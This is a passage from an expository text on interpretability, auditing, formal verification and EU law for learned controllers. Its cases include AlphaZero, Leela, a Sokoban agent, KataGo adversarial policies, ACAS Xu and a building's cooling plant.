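To find out whether the network uses a quantity, she has to change activations while the network runs and watch the output. One common method, activation patching, replaces an activation with its value from a run on different readings. When the water is 1 degree too warm and the pressure has risen by 0.2 bar, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the valve opens to 60%. With the water on target, both units are 1 and it opens to 50%. If she runs the network on the warm readings but with h₁ set to its value from the other run, the valve opens to 52%. Replacing only h₂ gives 58%, and replacing only h₃ would change nothing. So h₁ accounts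 for 8 of the 10 percentage points of difference and h₂ for the other 2.

Interventions can mislead too. They may create combinations of activations that no input would produce, and a big enough disturbance anywhere will change the output of most networks. Researchers therefore need a comparison, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Early work on AlphaZero used probes without interventions. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, represents the ideas human players use. They chose concepts that a programmer can write as a formula, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or how the chess engine Stockfish scores the threats on the board. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at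 every layer of the network and at many points in its training.

The probes could recover many of these concepts, at least in part. Many did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly with depth and usually levelled off by the tenth of the 20 layers. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network did worse, so training had made the concepts easier to read. But the match with human ideas was not permanent. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations came to resemble Stockfish's score for threats and then moved away from it.

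Some of the worst errors came from a probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 positions it gave a result far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The network may already have counted the capture, which Stockfish's formula had not.

McGrath and colleagues state that their method shows correlation, not causation. They also studied the network without its search, and AlphaZero does not always play the move the network ranks highest. Their results therefore describe what the network had learned about chess but do not explain any of AlphaZero's moves.

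### Looking for concepts that people lack

An overlapping team then searched for ideas that human players do not have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the team's 2023 preprint, describes the method. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the team used the search tree instead. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. For each position, MCTS supplied the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several that it rejected.

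Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected line. The method looks for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (The chosen line has to score higher by some minimum margin, since otherwise a vector of zeros would do.) The result stands for something that the chosen line has more of at every step. Reversing the inequality finds something that the chosen line avoids.

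Many such vectors fit only one position or repeat what players already know. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers collected other positions that fitted its vector. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Versions trained this way learned faster than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

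To test novelty, the team checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each candidate's vector better than activations from grandmasters' games. This test removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first stage, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both. A concept can pass this test and still be familiar to a grandmaster who has never played a game that shows it.

### Four grandmasters

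Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

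| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. The paper reports a gain of 6% for the fourth player, but the counts give about 9 percentage points. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

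Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may have learned only to expect complicated, counterintuitive moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions could have tested this, as the comparison did for the student networks, but the main text doesn't describe one.

The players saw positions and continuations without labels or any explanation in words, and the method produces no written description of a concept. The researchers tried to describe one concept themselves, as a way of improving one's pieces by exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but they concede that it may not be clear what the concept's examples have in common.

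One of those examples does explain a move. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and have the better position. Without the advance, White would be lost. This is a good contrastive explanation of a single decision, but people worked it out from the line of play that the search returned, and the vector only helped them choose which position to look at.

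The building manager could learn from her planner in the same way. After studying twenty afternoons when it made strange choices, she might become good at guessing when it will pick setting 8 but still be unable to write down a reason.

### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero looks ahead by searching, but a network might also learn to look ahead within a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, with the search switched off. Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change what it stored about one square.

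In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead to the rook move, its choice should depend on what it stores about h4, although no piece moves there for another two turns.

To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They ran Leela on the changed position, then copied its activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original position. They measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to that move.

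Across about 22,500 puzzles, patching the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55, or from 50% to 37%, for even the most sensitive square in each puzzle other than that one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

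The researchers also found one route by which this information reaches the decision. Leela is a transformer, so it passes information between squares through components called attention heads, each of which computes a weight for every pair of squares. One head in the twelfth layer often moves information from the later landing square back to the first one, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the later landing square with 92% accuracy, against 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

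Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because such puzzles are more likely to require looking ahead. The positions they studied were therefore not typical. They followed only the best line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, and they do not know exactly what algorithm it uses. They also used a version of Leela retrained to use only the current position, not the preceding ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which uses the same version, reports that this version performs as well as the original.

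### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further and changed what an agent planned to do. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move, but it has no simulator or search program.

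The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board. Drawn on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became better predictions of what it later did.

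To test whether the agent followed these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

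| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, though their success varied greatly between vectors. Without this comparison, a high success rate for the probe vectors would have meant little. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mostly of examples in which a decoded route runs into an obstacle and a longer one replaces it.

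This agent counts as a feedback controller because it has no separate search, yet its activations seem to contain routes that it considered and dropped. Questions about the alternatives such an agent rejected may therefore have answers even though no search tree exists. An investigator with the weights and every observation since the start of the level could recompute the activations and decode the routes.

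### Valves and drones

None of these experiments involved a network that steers a physical machine. Board games suit the method because each square gives researchers a place to look and there are few possible moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

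The racing drone Swift would be an interesting case because Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that it optimises over a longer stretch of track than human pilots do. Researchers could train a probe to predict from Swift's activations where the drone will be half a second later. The policy's inputs already include estimates of position and velocity, which predict much of that, so the probe would have to beat one trained on the inputs alone. The researchers would then have to change the predicted position inside the network and check whether the commands changed to match.

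Researchers might find no plan in Swift's policy. It has only two hidden layers, compared with Leela's 15, which leaves little room for working through later steps. Training may have reinforced commands that lead to tight turns without producing any representation of the upcoming turn.

### From averages to one decision

Most of these figures are averages over many positions, so a general finding can give the wrong reason for a particular move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the chess network "forgets", and concluded that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles but learned priors override it. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead might wrongly attribute such a move to look-ahead.

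Interventions can also target a single decision. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, patching h4 reduced the network's preference for the knight move. This is direct evidence that the preference depended on information about h4, which an attribution could not establish. It does not show which other moves the network evaluated or why it rated them lower.

An investigator could do the same after a Sokoban agent, or a warehouse robot with a similar network, pushed a box into a corner. She would decode its plan at that moment, erase the planned push from the activations and see whether the action changed, with random vectors for comparison. If the action changed only when she erased the plan, she would have good evidence that the plan caused the push. To learn why the agent had formed such a bad plan, she would have to trace it back through earlier steps. If her probes found no plan, the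 agent might still have had one, because a probe finds only the quantities it was trained to find.

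## Auditing a controller without explaining each decision

An investigator can spend weeks probing one decision and still not find the reason for it. But an auditor can, within limits, answer some of the building manager's other questions without knowing the reason, such as whether the network issued a recorded command, how often the plant is likely to fail, and whether the controller could ever freeze a pipe. To do this, the auditor relies on records, tests, proofs and a safety device that works whatever the network does.

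### Records and replay

To replay a decision, the auditor runs the controller again on its original inputs and checks whether it produces the same action. For the valve, he needs the sensor readings exactly as the network received them, the time of each reading, the weights in use and the command the network sent. If the controller has a memory or relies on a Kalman filter, he also needs the values stored there at some earlier moment and every reading since. The log should also include the position the valve took, in case something overrode the command.

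The storage is cheap. If the plant records 100 signals of 4 bytes each, 100 times a second, it produces

100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 bytes a second,

or about 3.5 gigabytes a day and 1.3 terabytes a year. A network the size of the drone Swift's takes up only about 84 kilobytes, so a company that retrains such a network every day can easily keep every version.

For the planner, the auditor also needs the forecasts, the random seed (the number from which a program generates all its random choices) and, ideally, a record of the search tree. Each simulation adds about one node, which stores a visit count, a value and a prior for each of 10 settings. At 4 bytes per number, a tree of 100,000 nodes takes 12 megabytes. The planner makes 288 decisions a day, so its trees take another 3.5 gigabytes a day.

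Even with all of this, a search that stops when time runs out may not replay exactly, because the number of simulations it completes depends on how busy the computer is. In the example with settings 8, 5 and 2, setting 5 would eventually have overtaken setting 8, so a faster computer could have made a different choice. If several processors run simulations at once, the order in which they finish also affects which branch the program tries next. Rounding can matter too, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) may differ in the last digit, which can decide a near tie.

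Designers can avoid much of this by fixing the number and order of the simulations, although a fixed order may slow the search. With a saved tree, the auditor can read the visit counts without repeating the search, but should still recompute a sample of the value estimates, since the tree alone does not prove that the stated network produced them.

A successful replay shows that the software issues this command when given these readings. This helps separate faults in the network from faults elsewhere, but it does not show that the readings were right or the command sensible. A failed replay means that the records are incomplete, the program does not run the same way twice, or someone has altered something. The auditor can replay a random sample every month to find these problems before an accident.

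### Three thousand hours without a failure

Suppose the plant runs for 3,000 hours, about four months, without a failure. Let p be the chance of a failure in any one hour. If the hours are independent, the chance of n faultless hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p that would give such a record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a controller runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. For n = 3,000 the bound is 0.001, so the strongest claim the record supports is under one failure per 1,000 hours. To support a claim of under one failure per million hours, the auditor would need three million faultless hours, or 342 years. If the auditor sees one failure in n hours, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

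This method needs no access to the weights and works for any kind of controller, but it assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. If the 3,000 hours ran from May to August, they are no evidence about frozen pipes in January. The hours must also come from the same controller. When engineers retrain a network every day, as with that of Luo and colleagues, each version runs for at most 24 hours, so the bound is one failure per eight hours unless the auditor has grounds to treat successive versions as alike. A simulator can supply millions of hours, but the bound then applies only to the simulated plant.

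### Strong programs with a systematic weakness

The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. For so few games, the exact bound is slightly below 3/n, and the results support at most a 14% chance of losing to opponents of that kind. This bound does not apply to an opponent that plays very differently.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and they used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Their opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs. Human experts learned its strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman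 programs.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but this had not removed the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions based on the known attacks to its training. For the other two, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new program with a different type of network. They then trained new opponents against each of the three.

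| Program | Visits per move | Games the trained opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo (2022), with a rule that blocks an earlier attack | No search | 100% |
| KataGo (2022), with the same rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo (2022), without the rule | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo (May 2024), trained on positions from known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
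| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search reduced the losses but did not prevent them. One new opponent won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The defences also increased the resources needed for an attack. The nine-round version had learned to beat every opponent from the earlier rounds, so it would have looked safe in a test against known attacks.

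A heatwave, a crowd and a faulty sensor may coincide at a cooling plant in a combination that ordinary tests don't cover. To search for such combinations, the auditor can train an opponent that chooses disturbances in a simulator to make the controller fail. If the opponent causes a failure, the auditor has a concrete case to replay. If it doesn't, the auditor still has no bound like 3/n on the failure rate, because another opponent might have succeeded.

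### Proofs about the whole loop

A proof can cover every case in a stated range, including cases that no one has tested. The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts from a set of states, such as all water temperatures between 6 and 10 degrees, and computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in one control period later. It repeats this step up to a chosen time. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the plant cannot reach an unsafe state within that time from any starting state in the range.

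The computed sets are usually larger than they need to be. If the water is on target and the pump pressure has risen by between 0 and 0.2 bar, both hidden units of the two-input valve network have the same value, between 0 and 1, so the opening, 48 + 4h₁ − 2h₂, is between 48% and 50%. A program that tracks only the range of each unit gets 46% to 52%, because it ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ are equal. The next temperature range will also be too wide, and the error can grow at every step. Splitting the pressure range in half and analysing each half narrows the result to between 47% and 51%, but doubles the computation.

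If an oversized set touches the unsafe region, the result is "undecided", and the controller may still be safe. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for learned controllers often had large errors of this kind.

A much-studied test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers compressed a large lookup table into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Most proofs about these networks covered a single use of one network, such as a proof that it commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that such proofs do not establish that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and on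 later commands.

Bak and Tran therefore analysed the whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that a computer could run the networks on every possible input. They then worked backwards from near-collisions. This search usually took no more than a minute to find starting states that led the aircraft to within 500 feet of each other, and the aircraft also came that close in the original system without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

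Bak and Tran then limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Within that range, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found another near-collision at 964 feet per second, below that range. The proof does not cover the original networks unless the aircraft also rounds their inputs in flight.

Random testing would probably have missed that failure. In 150 million random simulations of encounters with a changing height difference, Bak and Tran found only about seven near-collisions, none with an own speed above 343 feet per second. Most batches of 1.5 million simulations would contain no near-collisions. From such a batch, a tester using the 3/n rule would correctly conclude that the rate was below one in 500,000, but would have no hint of the failure at 964 feet per second.

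Two annual competitions track what such tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that analysed networks in isolation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of four programs on 12 problems in which a network controls a simulated system. One program, CORA, proved that the requirement was met in 14 of 23 instances, found a violation in 7 and left 2 undecided.

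*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a newer program that analyses the plant and the network together. The paper tests it on versions of these problems in which time advances in steps.

| Problem | Hidden layers × units | State variables | Control steps | CORA, continuous time | CLIPPER, time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 6 | 50 | Proved | Proved |
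| Simple car model | 1 × 500 | 4 | 50 | Proved | Proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 2 × 64 | 4 | 30 | Proved | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 50 | Proved | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 4 | 40 | Undecided | Undecided |

These networks are about as large as Swift's, so network size is not the only obstacle. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) names the "curse of dimensionality", which means that the work of verification can multiply with every added state variable. In the problems Akinwande and colleagues studied, most of the error came from approximating the plant, not the network. The docking problem has only four variables, but its range of starting states is wide.

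Proofs are also limited in time, since fifty steps would cover only half a second of valve commands. The CORA team proved that a network balances a pole for ten seconds, or 500 steps, but only after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original region. None of these problems involves a controller that searches, and an MCTS planner may run its network 100,000 times for one decision.

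The way a network is trained can make proofs about it easier. For the robot that avoids an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds to analyse a network with ordinary training and 2 seconds for one trained on whole sets of possible states.

A proof also applies only to the equations it uses. CORA proved that a single pendulum meets its requirement in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues report that the requirement fails when the same pendulum is modelled in steps of 0.05 seconds. The auditor therefore has to ask which model better describes the real machine.

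Cameras make the task much harder. Akinwande and colleagues also examined an emergency braking system whose controller works from images, which another network generates from the distance to the obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER's team settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752. Almost all the newly settled cells apparently needed no analysis of the network, because the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked.

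### A monitor that can take over

An engineer can design the plant to support this kind of argument by adding a simple monitor that overrides the network near a limit. Suppose the chilled water must never fall below 2 degrees. Its temperature is steady when the valve is 48% open, and each percentage point above that cools the water by 0.002 degrees per second. The valve takes five seconds to close from fully open.

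In the worst case, the valve is fully open when the monitor starts to close it. The water keeps cooling for 2.6 seconds, until the valve passes 48%. During that time the opening averages 26 points above 48%, so the water cools by 26 × 0.002 × 2.6 = 0.14 degrees. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.2 degrees, a monitor that closes the valve at 2.4 degrees will keep the water above 2 degrees whatever the network commands.

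The auditor can check this guarantee without the network's weights by examining one comparison, one backup command and the assumptions about the plant. But the guarantee fails if the valve sticks, and it covers only freezing. Closing the valve for too long could overheat the building, and a monitor against overheating might issue the opposite command.

The monitor reduces performance more if the plant works best close to the limit. If the water normally stays at 8 degrees, the monitor will hardly ever act. But suppose a learned controller uses 9% less energy than the standard rules, and a monitor returns control to those rules a tenth of the time. The energy savings fall to 8.1% if they are spread evenly over time, and further if the monitor acts when the learned controller saves most.

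A racing drone would lose much more. At MonoRace's top speed of 28 metres per second, the drone needs nearly six metres to stop, even when braking at 7 g. A monitor that required it to be able to stop before any obstacle would make it slow down at every gate.

The rule that Wang and colleagues added to KataGo was a monitor of this type, since it blocked certain moves regardless of the network's output. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither used search, so the rule weakened KataGo only slightly. It stopped the attack it was designed for, but the next opponent found another weakness.

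*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests matching safeguards to the possible harm. Automatic protection of the power grid may need a fallback and conditions for manual control, while energy reports for customers can tolerate more automation. *Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality* proposes estimating how critical each decision is and involving a person in the critical ones. This would suit the five-minute planner but not a racing drone, which acts too fast for a person to step in.

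### What an explanation would add

Suppose a pipe in a plant without this monitor freezes one night in January. Each kind of evidence would help the auditor, but an explanation could add to each.

| Evidence | What the auditor learns | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The network opened the valve to 90% on the recorded readings | Which pattern in the readings led to this |
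| 3,000 faultless hours | Failures are rare in weather like that of the test | Whether the network treats a January night differently |
| Proof for a range of states | Whether the night began outside the range where freezing is impossible | What goes wrong outside that range |
| Log of a monitor at a similar plant | How often that network requested a dangerous opening | Whether those requests have a common cause |

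A few seconds before one of the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, engineers could retrain the networks with an input that has no jump, and testers would know to look for other failures at the same angle. Bak and Tran formed this hypothesis without interpreting the network's weights, by studying an example they got from a failed proof.

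If engineers don't know why a controller fails, their repair may cover only the examples found so far. In the decision tree for Pong, engineers could see the faulty part and correct it by adding one question. KataGo's developer could only add examples of the attacks to its training, and new variants still worked. People understand this weakness well enough to teach novices to avoid it with a short description, which also covers variants the novices have never seen. But that description does not explain why the networks fail to learn the same thing.

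KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arises because this type of network learns from local patterns and does not apply what it has learned to larger ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with their new program, which used another type of network and still lost 78% of its games. They now think self-play training is a more likely cause. The developer's explanation was plausible, but an engineer who trusted it without testing it would have rebuilt the program and kept the weakness.

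## Law, official guidance and responsibility for unexplained decisions

An auditor can replay a decision only if someone kept the records and is required to hand them over. After a pipe freezes, the building manager also needs to know whether anyone has to explain the decision to her and who should be held responsible for the damage. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on these questions, but they don't cover many ordinary plant controllers.

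### Which controllers the AI Act covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A controller can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an independent assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use; point 2 covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

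Whether the rules apply therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety component. Under the amended Article 6, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system does not qualify if it is used only for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation or automation. But it does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product an energy saver.

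The manager's planner probably falls outside them anyway. To fall within them, it would have to be part of a listed product or a listed kind of infrastructure, even if its chilled water served an operating theatre and a failure could harm patients.

| Learned controller | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Energy-saving planner for an office building | Not high-risk |
| Safety shutdown for a district heating network | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
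| Safety component of a lift | High-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of an industrial machine | Mostly left to the EU's separate machinery rules |
| Controller built only for fusion experiments | Outside the Act, as scientific research |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the dates by postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III and by a year for Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

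The rules also exempt a high-risk controller already in use when they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether daily retraining, as in Luo and colleagues' chiller controller, would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Logs, information and oversight

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log, including some of the input data, for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, but it has no such list for plant controllers. A heating company might therefore comply by logging only alarms and setting changes, which would not be enough to replay a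 decision.

Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a pipe cracks in January and someone notices the damage in August, the supplier may already have deleted the log. Six months of the cooling plant's full sensor record would take up only about 630 gigabytes, so saving storage is a weak reason to delete it. Suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may be able to find out how engineers designed the controller but not what it did when the pipe cracked.

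Article 13 covers what the supplier tells the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but a deployer can interpret "open the valve to 60%" without knowing why the network chose it. The instructions must give the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A supplier with an explanation tool therefore has to describe it, but the article doesn't clearly oblige a supplier to build one.

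Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require anyone to confirm a controller's commands, which would be impossible at 100 a second. An alarm, a manual mode and a safe stop would be more realistic oversight for a valve.

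### A right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This is at most a contrastive or purpose-based explanation, and the wording does not require an account of a network's internal calculations.

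The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to the systems listed in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2", which is critical infrastructure (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's copy of the text as amended). If the safety controller of a heating network cuts off heat to a street, the residents have no right to an explanation under Article 86, however badly the decision affects them.

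The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 before the classification of Annex III systems takes effect in December 2027.

A second right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points out in an opinion piece that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where the GDPR does not already provide a right to an explanation.

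In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case (C-203/22) in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated check rated the customer as too great a risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

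The court thus rejected the complete trace as an explanation and suggested a counterfactual instead. A counterfactual can be true and still leave out most of how a network works, so this is a fairly modest standard that a supplier can often meet.

Most plant control falls outside the GDPR because it does not use personal data. Water temperatures and pump pressures are not information about an identifiable person, and a valve command is not a decision about one. But if a European service used the paratransit planner of An and colleagues to schedule named passengers, and the planner refused someone a trip to a hospital appointment, that passenger might have a right to an explanation. The service could reply that a human dispatcher made the final decision, but this reply would be weak if dispatchers almost always accepted the planner's choice. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit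 score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

### Guidance for plants, grids and aircraft

Official guidance covers many controllers that these laws leave out. In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published advice on AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists lack of explainability as a risk. If engineers can't tell how a model reaches its decisions, they may struggle to diagnose errors or audit the system, and the plant may take longer to recover from a fault.

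The agencies advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps, so that investigators can trace decisions. The log should also distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. This distinction would have helped in Luo and colleagues' work on chillers, where the building's own system could override the AI's commands.

The guidance urges caution with systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends limiting such control when no human is involved. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, lists keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions among the main measures. With a fast controller, a person can only be involved at a few chosen points, such as when a temperature crosses a threshold. The agencies also want every system to be able to fall back on conventional automation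 or manual control.

The guidance is less consistent on explanation tools. It suggests that operators ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions and explore readable models where possible, but it also calls the adequacy of explanation tools for operational technology an open question. That caution is the safer guide, because saliency maps and Shapley values often mislead.

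All of this advice is voluntary, and CISA states that it creates no new requirements, but an operator could make parts of it legally binding by writing them into a contract. The agencies suggest, for example, that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can take inappropriate action, and that operators keep the ability to turn off AI features.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in the United States and much of Canada, but its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is not one of them. The paper mainly treats these tools as support for human operators. That approach suits a program that recommends how to switch the grid's connections, if the operator has several minutes to consider the advice, but it is less useful for a controller that acts on its own.

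In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates operational explanations from those for development and for use after a flight. A pilot needs relevant information at the right level of detail and early enough to act on it. Engineers and accident investigators can wait longer, but they need recorded data.

In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work. They cover networks trained on prepared datasets, but not yet reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the racing drone Swift and the tokamak controllers.

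### When nobody could have predicted the action

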